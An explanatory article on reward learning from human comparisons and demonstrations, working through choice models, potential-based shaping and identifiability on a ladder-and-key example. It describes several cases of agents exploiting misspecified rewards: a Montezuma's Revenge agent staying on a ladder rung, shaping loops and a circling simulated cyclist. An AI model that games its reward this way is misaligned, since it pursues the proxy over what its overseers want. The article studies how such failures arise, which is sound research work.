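# Does reward learning recover reward or value when trajectories are long?

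## Reward, value and how a reward function is learned

Reward learning is a group of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from the person's choices or demonstrations. These methods produce a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action. Engineers then train an agent, a program that acts, to make the total of these numbers as large as possible. A programmer can write the reward function for chess by hand, assigning 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to everything else, as *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Van Roy, 2025), points out. It is harder to write a formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, the two examples that *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses to explain why one might learn the reward function instead.

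A choice can have more than one explanation. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that watches Alice pick vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. In the first case, the assistant should cook vegetables more often; in the second, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Taste in this example is reward, which is what a thing is worth in itself, by the person's own ends. The health that Alice expects later gives the vegetables value, which is the total reward she expects to follow from them. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) makes the same distinction with chess, where a player may nearly always prefer to capture the opposing queen but want only to win.

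Someone who judges a long trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) sees more of the consequences and has less to guess at. Marklund and colleagues still expect the standard method to recover "some confluence" of reward and value, rather than reward alone, as trajectories get longer.

### A ladder and a key

In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to fetch a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that maximised a learned reward in this game, climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They cite *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) as the source. Van Roy credits the earlier experiments of Christiano and colleagues, but *Montezuma's Revenge* was one of three games that Ibarz and colleagues added to Christiano's selection.

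A simplified ladder is enough to define the terms. Its rungs are numbered from 0 at the bottom to n at the top. On any rung, the agent can climb one rung, descend one or stay, each for a reward of 0. From the top rung, it can also jump to the key, which gives a reward of M and ends the episode. The numbers below use n = 10 and M = 100.

The agent's *state*, s, is the rung it stands on, and its *action*, a, is what it does there. A *policy*, π, is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The *reward* r(s, a) is 100 for the jump and 0 for everything else. The *return* is the total reward along a trajectory, with later steps counting for less:

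G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the *discount factor*, is the weight on the next step's reward relative to this one's. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts on rung 8, climbs twice and jumps has a return of 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 100 = 81. An agent looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 10 steps in this case. Ibarz and colleagues trained their agents with γ = 0.99, which corresponds to about 100 steps, on a reward learned from 25-step clips.

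*Value* is the expected return from a state onward. It depends on what the agent will do:

Vπ(s) = expected G, starting in s and following π

V*(s) = the largest Vπ(s) that any policy achieves

The top rung has value 0 for an agent that never moves. The optimal value V* of that rung is 100, since the best policy jumps immediately. V* is 90 one rung lower, and 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35, on the ground.

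The *action value* is the expected return from taking a particular action now and behaving optimally afterwards, and the *advantage* is how far that falls short of the best action (s′ is the state that follows):

Q*(s, a) = expected value of r(s, a) + γV*(s′)

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

On rung 9, where V* = 90, the numbers are as follows.

| Action on rung 9 | Next rung | Q* | A* |
|---|---|---|---|
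| Climb | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Stay | 9 | 81 | −9 |
| Descend | 8 | 72.9 | −17.1 |

All three actions pay the same reward, namely nothing. Any difference between them comes from the future.

Some authors do without discounting and rank policies by *average reward*, the reward per step over an endless run:

rπ = limit, as T grows, of the expected value of (r₀ + r₁ + … + r at step T − 1) / T

This measure is useless on the ladder as it stands, because a single reward of 100 averages out to 0 over an endless run. If the agent instead returns to the ground after each jump, a full cycle takes ten climbs and one jump, for an average of 100/11, or about 9.1 per step. An agent that stays on the top rung averages 0. Marklund and colleagues use this criterion to define value as the expected total of rewards in excess of the optimal average. Each climb earns 9.1 less than that average, so each rung is worth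 9.1 more than the one below it.

The person who watches the agent has an estimate of value too, and it need not equal V*. Suppose that it rises evenly, from 0 on the ground to M at the top:

V(k) = kM/n, or 10k with the numbers above

A person might make this estimate by assuming that the agent is as likely to slip down a rung as to climb one, and that it fails if it returns to the ground. The chance of reaching the top from rung k is then exactly k/n. The estimate rises evenly with each rung, as value does under average reward. It differs from the discounted V*, which is already 35 on the ground, but in both cases higher rungs are better and the reward for standing on a rung is 0.

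### Comparisons and demonstrations

Christiano and colleagues popularised one of the two main ways to learn a reward. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which clip was better. Contractors could also mark the clips as equally good or decline to compare them, and the researchers dropped the pairs that contractors declined to compare. A typical answer took three to five seconds, and a task needed half an hour to five hours of a person's time.

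To get from answers to rewards one needs a model of how people choose. The usual one gives each segment (a finite stretch of behaviour, here a clip) a score equal to the sum of the learned rewards inside it. Write r̂ for the learned reward and R̂(A) for the sum of r̂ over the steps of segment A. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = exp R̂(A) / (exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R̂(A) − R̂(B))))

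The probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. This is the logistic choice model, which statisticians also call the Bradley–Terry model. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to predict a player's chance of winning from the gap in points.

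Training consists of finding the r̂ that makes the recorded answers as likely as possible. In practice that means minimising the loss

loss(r̂) = −Σ [ μ(A) log P(A over B) + μ(B) log P(B over A) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs in the data. If the person chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0; for a tie both are ½. A choice to which the model gave a 73% chance adds 0.31 to the loss, and one to which it gave 27% adds 1.31. Suppose that people compare the same two segments 100 times and pick A 73 times. The loss is then smallest when R̂(A) exceeds R̂(B) by log(73/27), very nearly 1. So the frequency of disagreement carries information about *how much* better A is. A person who never wavered would reveal only the order.

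Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel: training the agent on the current r̂, asking people to compare new pairs of clips of its behaviour, and updating r̂ to fit their answers. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. Feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Ibarz and colleagues used the same formula and loss.

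The sum of true rewards inside a segment is its *partial return*, and a person who chooses by partial return ignores anything that happens after the last step. Christiano and colleagues did not discount the rewards in this sum, which amounts to assuming that people do not care when in the clip a good thing happens. On the ladder, a clip in which the agent climbs from rung 3 to rung 6 and one in which it descends from 6 to 3 both have a partial return of 0. A person who followed the model would be equally likely to choose either clip, but it seems unlikely that many people would be so indifferent.

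Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the other main approach, starts from demonstrations. The learner watches an expert act and asks which reward function would make that behaviour sensible. This requires a model of how the expert plans. Some IRL methods assume that the expert is optimal. Others allow for mistakes, and a common assumption is that the expert picks an action with a probability that falls off exponentially as the action gets worse:

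π(a | s) is proportional to exp(λA*(s, a))

λ sets how reliable the expert is. With λ = 0.1, an expert on rung 9 climbs 63% of the time, stays 26% and descends 11%. Related methods replace A* with an action value that includes a bonus for keeping the policy random.

IRL models the future consequences of actions. The expert climbs the ladder because it leads to the key, so a learner that knows how the ladder works can explain the climbing without assigning any reward to the rungs. The logistic model of comparisons, however, has no term for what happens after the clip. If people care about what happens then, the fit can account for it only through r̂.

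These methods can also be combined. Ibarz and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate an expert's play and then collected comparisons. In some runs they added automatic comparisons, in which a clip from the expert was always preferred to a clip from the early agent.

### Paying for progress without changing the goal

Engineers have long added rewards for progress by hand, a practice called shaping, because an agent rewarded only at the end may take a long time to find the goal by chance. Shaping is easy to get wrong. Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated cyclist received reward for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

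Klassen's toy version has a row of states with a goal worth 100 at the right end and a penalty of 1 per step. If each step to the right also earns a bonus of 3, a step right followed by a step left earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1. Without discounting, an agent that shuttles back and forth for ever therefore earns more than any agent that goes to the goal.

The remedy is to charge for the way back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that one may add to the reward any term of the form

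F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which policies are optimal. Φ, the *potential*, can be any function of the state, and the method goes by the name of potential-based shaping. In Klassen's example, with a potential that rises by 3 per state and no discounting, a step right earns a bonus of 3 and a step left costs an extra 3. The shuttle now loses 2 per round, just as it did before anyone added a bonus.

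On the ladder, if the potential is the person's estimate V(k) = 10k and we ignore discounting for now, climbing a rung gives a reward of 10, descending a rung gives −10 and staying gives 0. Going from rung 8 up to rung 10 and back gives a total of 10 + 10 − 10 − 10 = 0. Every loop sums to zero, because each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves.

With discounting the terms cancel along any path, closed or not. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the γΦ(s₁) drops out. After T steps all that survives is

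γᵀ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

As T grows, the first part shrinks to zero, so the shaping adds −Φ(first state) in total, whatever the agent does. Suppose an agent is on the top rung and γ = 0.9. If it stays forever, the shaping adds 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 at every step, which totals −100 after discounting. If it jumps, it moves to an end state whose potential is 0, and the shaping adds −100 at once. Because the shaping adds the same total either way, jumping is still better by 100, as it was without shaping.

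Klassen gives a compact proof. The optimal action values satisfy

Q*(s, a) = expected value of r(s, a) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right. The result is the same equation for the shaped reward r + F, with Q* − Φ in the place of Q*. Every action in a given state has therefore lost the same amount, Φ(s), and the ranking of actions is as before. Advantages do not change at all. The shift holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

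Without discounting, the theorem requires every policy to reach the end state eventually, and an agent that can stay on a rung forever violates this condition. On the undiscounted ladder, an agent that climbs from the ground and stays on the top rung earns 100 in bonuses and never loses them, so this policy ties with fetching the key. A discount factor below 1 removes the problem.

Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Adding V itself to the reward, rather than the change in V, is one such change. With γ = 0.9, a top rung that gives a reward of 100 at every step has a value of 1,000 for an agent that stays there.

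### What the data leave undetermined

Shaping matters for reward learning because a learner cannot always detect it. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) asked how much an unlimited amount of a given kind of data reveals about the reward. If two reward functions would produce identical data, an algorithm can choose between them only by some prior preference. At best, it can recover the reward up to changes that don't affect the data.

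The simplest such change is to add a constant c to the reward of every step. This raises the scores of two clips of equal length by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same. Christiano and colleagues noted that their data did not determine the rewards' constant offset, and they rescaled r̂ to have an average of zero. The constant can change which policy is best when the agent can end the episode. On the ladder with γ = 0.9, a constant above about 11.1 makes it better to stay on the top rung forever than to jump and end the episode. In a task without an end, the constant raises every policy's return equally, so the best policy stays the same. Ibarz and colleagues' task was roughly of this kind, since they hid the end of each game from the agent and let one game run into the next.

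People's choices also don't determine the scale of the rewards, though this is harmless for choosing a policy. Doubling both the rewards and the noise in people's choices leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, and nobody knows the noise level in advance.

The length of what people compare makes a larger difference. Skalse and colleagues show that the data determine the reward of every transition that can occur if people choose by partial return, with logistic noise of a known level, and compare segments of every length, including single steps and empty segments. If people compare only complete trajectories from the start, the data cannot rule out potential-based shaping whose potential is the same in every possible starting state. Because of the cancellation above, the shaping terms over a complete trajectory sum to minus the potential of the starting state. That sum is the same for both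 trajectories, so the comparison does not change. In a segment that stops halfway, the potential of the last state also remains in the sum. With V as the potential and no discounting, shaping adds 30 to the climb from rung 3 to rung 6 and subtracts 30 from the descent, so choices between them would reveal it. Demonstrations from a noisy expert also cannot rule out shaping, among other changes to the reward.

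The ambiguity from shaping is harmless for an agent that will act in the same environment, because shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The ambiguity that comparisons leave also doesn't allow a reward function that gives an agent extra reward at every step it stays on a high rung. With enough choices that follow the partial return, the logistic fit would assign the same reward to staying on rung 9 as to staying on rung 1. Skalse and colleagues assume throughout that the data are generated by the process the algorithm is designed for, and they doubt that this is ever exactly true of people. If a reward function that fits well does give extra reward for staying on higher rungs, the people who compared the clips were most likely not adding up the rewards inside them.

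## What people judge when they compare two pieces of behaviour

People who prefer a clip of an agent climbing the ladder to a clip of it descending are probably thinking about what comes next. Marklund and colleagues start from this premise. They think people's beliefs about how best to reach a goal often distort the reward functions that should express the goal itself.

People can take the future into account in more than one way, and two models of choice compete with partial return on this point.

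### Three ways to score a segment

All three models give each segment a score and put the difference between two scores into the logistic formula. Write R for the partial return of a segment with T steps. The scores are

partial return: R = r₀ + r₁ + … + r at step T − 1

bootstrapped return: R + V(last state)

negative regret: A*(s₀, a₀) + A*(s₁, a₁) + … + A* at step T − 1

Marklund and Van Roy proposed bootstrapped return as a general model of choice. Its V is the person's own estimate of what will follow the segment, which may be wrong. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret, the total by which the actions in a segment fall short of optimal ones. Regret is 0 if every action in the segment is optimal and positive otherwise. People who follow this model tend to choose the segment with less regret, which requires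 them to tell good actions from bad ones.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with clips of two cars. The first speeds towards a brick wall, and its clip stops just before the crash. The second starts out on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −100 for a crash, −5 for a scrape and 0 for ordinary driving. Suppose also that the first car can no longer avoid the wall when its clip ends, and that the second could not have done better than a scrape. The partial return is then 0 for the car about to crash and −5 for the car that is now safe, so the partial return model predicts that people will choose the car about to crash 99% of the time.

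Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot looking for treasure, where each step has a small negative reward. In one segment, the robot takes one step away from the treasure, and in the other it takes two steps towards the treasure but does not reach it. Suppose the robot moves along a row of cells numbered 0 to 7, starting in cell 1, with the treasure in cell 7. Each step has a reward of -1, and reaching the treasure adds 20 and ends the episode. The optimal value of a cell is then 20 minus its distance from the treasure, so it is 14 in cell 1, 13 in cell 0 and 16 in cell 3.

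| Segment | Partial return | Bootstrapped return, with V = V* | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car heads for the wall | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Robot takes one step away | −1 | 12 | 2 |
| Robot takes two steps towards | −2 | 14 | 0 |

In both cases, the segment that most people would presumably choose scores better on bootstrapped return and regret, while the other scores better on partial return. The robot's step away from the treasure has the higher partial return only because it is shorter. Giving both segments the same length would not help much, since two steps away would then have the same partial return as two steps towards the treasure, and the partial return model would predict that people are equally likely to choose either.

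### When the models make the same predictions

In the treasure example, the approaching robot leads by 2 on bootstrapped return and also by 2 on regret. This follows from the definitions. If each action always leads to the same next state and there is no discounting, then Q*(s, a) is the reward plus V*(s′), and so

A*(s, a) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

When we add these up over a segment, the values of the states in the middle cancel, as the potentials did in shaping. What remains is

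regret = V*(first state) − (R + V*(last state))

Negative regret is therefore the bootstrapped return minus the value of the first state. If two segments start in the same state, subtracting that value doesn't change the difference between their scores. The regret and bootstrapped return models then predict the same choice probabilities, provided that the person's V is V*. This also holds with discounting, as long as both models use it.

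If the segments also end in terminal states, after which there are no more rewards, V* of the last state is 0 and the bootstrapped return is just R. All three models then predict the same preferences. This is the case when people compare complete trajectories from a common start. Knox and colleagues caution that people may not value the time after the end at zero. If finishing a task frees the agent to do something else useful, a person may prefer the trajectory that ends sooner more strongly than its rewards can explain.

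Partial and bootstrapped return also give the same comparison when both segments end in the same state. Bootstrapped return adds the same V to both scores, whatever value the person believes that state has, so V cancels.

Bootstrapped return and regret can rank two segments differently when the segments start in different states. For a single step, the discounted bootstrapped return is the action value Q*. On the ladder with γ = 0.9, one step down from rung 9 has a return of 72.9 and a regret of 17.1, while one step up from rung 2 has a return of about 43 and a regret of 0. People will choose the step down if they judge how well things stand at the end, because the agent is still near the key, and the step up if they judge whether the agent did the right thing.

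Chance can also make judgements by return differ from judgements by regret. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action that gives 0 and a gamble that gives either 11 or −10 with equal probability, after which the episode ends. The gamble is the better action because it is worth 0.5 on average. If it loses, its partial return and bootstrapped return are both −10, so under both models, people should prefer the safe action. But the lost gamble has a regret of 0 and the safe action has a regret of 0.5, so a person who chooses by regret will lean slightly towards the lost gamble. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in both ways.

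### The delivery experiment

Testing which model describes people best requires a task with known rewards, so that V* can be calculated. Knox and colleagues built a game in which a van makes a delivery on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination gives 50 and hitting a sheep gives −50, and either one ends the episode. Each step subtracts 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin in a cell adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1.

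The researchers recruited 143 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They described the rewards as amounts of money and told people that the goal was the best financial outcome for the van. People drove the van on several practice maps. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most three steps long. They could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers left out the "can't tell" answers.

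They also removed 58 people who did badly on a test of whether they understood the game, and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 50 people and 1,812 choices. The results therefore describe people who understood the task well, and may not hold for careless or confused raters.

Knox and colleagues first tested whether the future affects people's choices at all. They took pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return and looked at how much V* changed between the first and last state of each segment. If people choose by partial return alone, this change should make no difference to their choices. But it correlated with their choices, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3 in both groups that had enough data to test, which is direct evidence that the future matters to them.

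They then measured how well each model predicted choices it had not been fitted to. The loss below is an average per choice, and lower is better.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Weighted sum of first-state value, partial return and last-state value | 0.548 |

Regret predicts individual choices better than partial return does, but neither predicts them very well. A model that gave every actual answer a probability of 54% would have a loss of about 0.62, and one that gave every answer 56% would have a loss of about 0.57. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because an answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.693 under all of these models. The researchers also deliberately included many pairs in which one segment had the higher partial return and the other had the lower regret, so the gap between the two models may be different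 for an ordinary collection of clips.

The weighted sum in the last row includes the other models as special cases. The table below gives each model's weights and the weights that best fit people's choices, scaled so that the largest is 1.

| | Value of first state | Partial return | Value of last state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 1 |
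| Best fit to people's choices | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave the value of the last state almost as much weight as the rewards inside the segment. The weight they gave the first state was about halfway between the weights that bootstrapped return and regret assign to it. Knox and colleagues did not report a loss for bootstrapped return alone, so their data do not show which model describes people better. When they used each model to learn reward functions from the same choices, regret did at least as well as bootstrapped return at every amount of data. This does not settle the question either, because a model can be useful for learning without being the better description of how people choose.

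Two features of the design limit what one can conclude from the weights. Knox and colleagues calculated them with the true V*, but had designed the game to make the best route from most positions hard to work out. People's own estimates of value may have been quite different. People also learned the rewards from the instructions. In most applications, nobody can tell the raters what the rewards are, because the raters are asked in order to find out.

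### Praise as a signal

People can also judge single actions by rewarding or punishing them. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked what people expect a learner to do with this feedback. A teacher might expect the learner to collect as much reward as possible. Or the teacher might use a reward to signal that an action was correct, and expect the learner to work out the intended behaviour. Both experiments supported the idea that people use rewards as signals.

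*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) extended this work to three sets of experiments. In the first experiment, people trained virtual dogs in a nine-tile yard to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. Each person watched 24 different dogs take one step each, and responded to each step on a sliding scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

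The researchers looked for loops that would earn a dog more reward than punishment, the same flaw as the bonus in Klassen's example. They found at least one in the feedback of 36 out of 39 people. In one loop, which earned an average of 1.20 per round, the dog walks most of the way along the path, cuts through the garden and returns to where it started. A dog that wanted as many treats as possible would keep circling and never go into the house.

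To test whether people had misjudged how a dog would add up scoldings and treats, Ho and colleagues asked them whether a dog would prefer various sequences of feedback to no feedback. They counted a loop through the garden only if the person's own answers implied that a dog would enjoy it. They also repeated the experiment with 80 new people, half of whom could give only physical feedback (from a shock to a biscuit) and half only verbal feedback. The loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group. The same tendency persisted in later experiments, in which people taught dogs that improved over time, some of which learned from the feedback.

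These results fit the premise, since a step along the path is correct only because of where it leads. They fit the regret model less well. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, which is close to judging each step by its advantage. However, an advantage is never above zero, so the advantages around a loop can't add up to more than zero. The loops appeared because people gave correct steps a positive reward instead of zero. Another 16 people rewarded nearly any step onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching the dogs to stay on the path before teaching them the whole route.

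The experiments also had people respond to individual steps, whereas in reward learning people choose between segments. We therefore cannot determine from the results which score belongs in the logistic formula.

### When people are wrong about the environment

Suppose the person watching the treasure-hunting robot wrongly believes that the row of cells wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. The person then thinks cell 0 is only one step from the treasure and gives it a value of 19. The step away now has a bootstrapped return of 18, against 14 for the two steps towards the treasure. The person will nearly always choose the step away, even though it moves the robot further from the treasure.

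A learner that uses the partial return model can explain this choice only by the rewards inside the segments. The regret model allows for beliefs, but the learner calculates advantages from how the environment really works and assumes that the person does the same. It then has to assign a large reward to something on the left to explain the step in that direction, although the person only wants the treasure. A learner that uses bootstrapped return can assign a high value to cell 0 and leave the reward on the treasure.

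If V can be anything, the learner might be able to explain the same choices with many different rewards. Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem shows that this does not happen under two assumptions, which they call axioms.

- **Reward representation.** Some reward function captures how the person ranks endless trajectories, including gambles between them. A higher average reward per step is better. If the averages are equal, the trajectory with the larger total of rewards above that average is better.
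- **Alignment.** The person has a fixed picture of what happens after a segment, made up of a policy and a belief about how the environment responds. The person prefers one segment to another exactly when they would prefer the endless trajectory that begins with it and continues according to this picture.

The picture may be false, but the long-run share of time it gives to each state must not depend on the starting state.

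The theorem has two parts. First, there is a reward function r and a value function V whose bootstrapped return reproduces all of the person's preferences between segments. Second, in *any* such pair, r ranks endless trajectories the way the person does. A learner that finds such a pair can discard V and keep r.

The proof of the first part subtracts the average reward of the imagined future from the reward at every step. After this subtraction, the rewards that follow a segment have a finite expected total, V, which depends only on the segment's last state. The person's beliefs affect r only through the average, which is the same at every step and therefore harmless when trajectories are endless.

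The second part relies on segments that end in the same state, so that V cancels. Two reward functions can each be scaled so that the state-action pair with the highest reward gets 1 and the one with the lowest gets 0. Suppose one function then gives a third pair 0.6 and the other gives it 0.4. A segment that repeats the third pair 1,000 times totals 600 under the first function and 400 under the second, while an equally long segment split evenly between the best and worst pairs totals about 500 under both. The functions predict opposite preferences between these segments, so they cannot both fit the person's preferences. The same argument works for any difference, however small, if the segments are long enough, so the preferences determine the reward up to a constant and a positive scale.

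The proof uses segments of any length, including ones that jump between unrelated states in ways a real environment may never allow. The learner also needs enough answers to identify the person's preference between every pair of segments. The answers may be noisy, as long as the person picks the preferred segment more than half the time. Marklund and Van Roy note that short segments can be enough if the noise follows the logistic formula, but this assumes more about people.

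The theorem also does not show that real people satisfy the axioms. A person who learns about the environment from watching a clip does not have fixed expectations about the future. A person who ignores the future altogether violates the second axiom as stated, though Marklund and Van Roy can handle this case by adding an imaginary state in which nothing further happens.

People who choose by regret are a more serious problem, because a learner that uses bootstrapped return can infer the wrong reward if those people have wrong beliefs about the environment. This concern is practical as well as theoretical, because the value of the first state influenced people's choices in the delivery experiment, and bootstrapped return has no term for that value. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding one, but the theorem does not cover the extended model.

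### People may not follow any single model

Knox and colleagues expect people to deviate from any simple model, including their own. In their data, the weighted sum predicted choices better than regret did, but its weights are averages over 50 people. Some may have looked mainly at where the van ended up, and others at whether it took a sensible route. The two styles of feedback in the dog experiment suggest that such differences can be large.

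The same person may also judge differently depending on what they are asked. Knox and colleagues are confident that training and interface design influence people's choices, so people could perhaps be trained to fit a chosen model. They told people in their experiment to care about the financial outcome, which may have drawn attention to how the trip would end. Raters told only to pick the better clip might give the last state more or less weight. The experiment did not vary the instructions, so it can't settle this.

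These objections do not show that people judge segments by partial return. Value gets into the learned reward whenever people's choices depend on what they expect to happen after the segment, even if they do not follow bootstrapped return or regret exactly. The objections matter more for correcting the problem, because a correction has to specify how people take the future into account.

Familiarity with the task probably matters too. The regret model requires people to recognise good actions, and Knox and colleagues accept that this is less realistic where people have less expertise. Marklund and Van Roy point out that one reason to build AI systems is to help with decisions that people cannot make well themselves. In such cases, raters may still have firm expectations about where a piece of behaviour is heading, but those expectations are more likely to be wrong.

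## The value function and the advantage function mistaken for reward

When people care about what comes after a segment, a learner that assumes partial return usually learns a mixture of reward and value that is hard to describe. But one can work out exactly what it recovers when the segments are single steps or when people choose by regret. Some of these mistakes ruin the agent's behaviour, and others do no harm. Partial return is still the usual assumption, according to *SP3O* (2026), a paper on training agents from segment comparisons without a separate reward model.

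### Single steps from the same state

Suppose that the reward depends on the state alone, and write r(s) for what it is worth to be in state s. A person compares two single steps from the same state s₀, one leading to state x and the other to state y. If the person chooses by bootstrapped return, the scores are r(s₀) + V(x) and r(s₀) + V(y). The reward of the shared first state cancels, so

P(x over y) = σ(V(x) − V(y))

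where σ is the logistic function from the choice model. Theorem 2 of Marklund and colleagues states what happens when a learner fits the partial return model to such choices. The learned reward is the person's value function, up to a constant:

r̂(s) = V(s) + constant, for every state s

The theorem needs unlimited data, comparisons that connect all the states, and a learner that counts the end state of each step when it adds up rewards.

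To prove it, start with the learner's predictions. The learner scores the two steps as r̂(s₀) + r̂(x) and r̂(s₀) + r̂(y), so it predicts that the person will choose x with probability σ(r̂(x) − r̂(y)). If the person really chooses x with probability p and the learner predicts q, the average loss on this pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This is smallest when q = p. Setting r̂ = V gives q = p on every pair at once, so no other function can have a lower loss. Any function with an equally low loss must also predict the right probability on every pair in the data. Because σ always increases, equal probabilities imply equal differences:

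r̂(x) − r̂(y) = V(x) − V(y)

This holds for any two states that people compare directly. If people compare x with y and y with w, adding the two differences gives the same result for x and w. When such chains link all the states, r̂ and V differ by the same amount at every state, which is the theorem's conclusion.

The true reward r no longer appears, and V can be any value function the person has. The person who wrongly believes that the treasure hunter's row of cells wraps around, for example, values cell 0 at 19 and cell 2 at 17. From comparisons of single steps out of cell 1, the learner would infer that cell 0's reward is 2 higher than cell 2's, although both are −1 per step.

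The ladder shows why the conditions matter. An agent on rung 5 can move to rung 4 or 6 or stay where it is, so comparing all three steps links neighbouring rungs into one chain. With the person's estimate V(k) = 10k, the learned reward rises by 10 per rung, although every rung has a true reward of 0. If people compared only climbing with descending, they would link rung 4 with rung 6 but never with rung 5. The learned reward could then be shifted by one constant on the even rungs and a different constant on the odd rungs.

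Unlimited data matters because the gaps in value are large. When two rungs differ by 10 in value, the person picks the lower one only about once in 22,000 comparisons. In a smaller sample, the person will probably pick the higher rung every time, and the loss then keeps falling as the learned gap grows. Engineers can limit the gap by penalizing large rewards, but its size then depends on the penalty. The learner would still get the order of the rungs right.

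The condition about the end state is easy to miss because Marklund and colleagues' general formula for the learner leaves out the last state of a segment, while their proof includes it. Without that state, both steps would have the score r̂(s₀), so the learner would predict 50% whatever r̂ was and learn nothing from the comparisons. The theorem therefore applies to a learner that scores every state in a segment, including the last.

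### A free constant in every state

A learner can also assign rewards to actions, as r̂(s, a). A single step then has the score r̂(s, a), and there is no end state to count. Suppose that each action has only one possible outcome and that the person's V is V*. The discounted bootstrapped return of a step is then Q*(s, a). By the same argument as before, the learner matches the differences between actions in the same state:

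r̂(s, a) − r̂(s, b) = Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b)

If all comparisons start from a shared state, none of them relates an action in one state to an action in another. The learned reward can therefore be

r̂(s, a) = Q*(s, a) + c(s)

with any c(s) at all, and a different one for each state. If c(s) = 0, this is the action value. If c(s) = −V*(s), it is the advantage. On rung 9, climbing beats staying by 9 in both cases, so Q* and A* predict the same choices and fit the data equally well.

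People's comparisons determine the scores of the compared actions up to an added constant. The same is true of learning from demonstrations, where the softmax function turns scores for several actions into probabilities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that adding one constant to all the scores leaves these probabilities unchanged, and that no other change to the scores does.

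The data cannot determine c(s), so it depends on the details of training. For example, a very small penalty on the squares of the learned rewards would centre them on zero in each state. On rung 9, the learned rewards would then be about 8.7 for climbing, −0.3 for staying and −8.4 for descending. These are neither action values nor advantages, though they fit the same choices.

### What each function pays on the top rung

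An agent that maximised only immediate reward could ignore c(s), because c(s) is the same for every action in a state. But agents are normally trained to maximise total reward over time, and their actions affect which states they visit, so c(s) acts as a reward for being in state s.

The difference is clear at the top rung, where V* = M. The table uses M = 100 and γ = 0.9 and omits any overall constant. As a reward, V depends only on the state, so an agent that jumps still collects 100 for the step it spent on the rung.

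| Function used as reward | Staying, per step | Staying forever, in total | Jumping at once, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward r | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Value V* | M = 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Action value Q* | γM = 90 | 900 | 100 |
| Advantage A* | −(1 − γ)M = −10 | −100 | 0 |

An agent that maximises V* or Q* stays on the rung forever, while one that maximises A* jumps to the key. Single-step comparisons from the same start cannot distinguish Q* from A*, even though they lead to these opposite behaviours.

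Using Q* as the reward misleads even an agent that barely looks ahead. Suppose engineers train the agent with a discount factor g, which may differ from the 0.9 used to compute the action values. Staying for one step and then jumping gives a return of 90 + 100g, while jumping at once gives 100, so waiting is better whenever g exceeds 0.1.

If V* or Q* is used as the reward, an agent can collect reward at every step by staying in a good position. The advantage, r + γV*(s′) − V*(s), subtracts the value of the state the agent was already in. Without discounting, the values cancel around any loop, so the advantages add up to the true rewards in the loop. With discounting, each step also subtracts (1 − γ) times the value of a state in the loop, which produces the −10 on the top rung.

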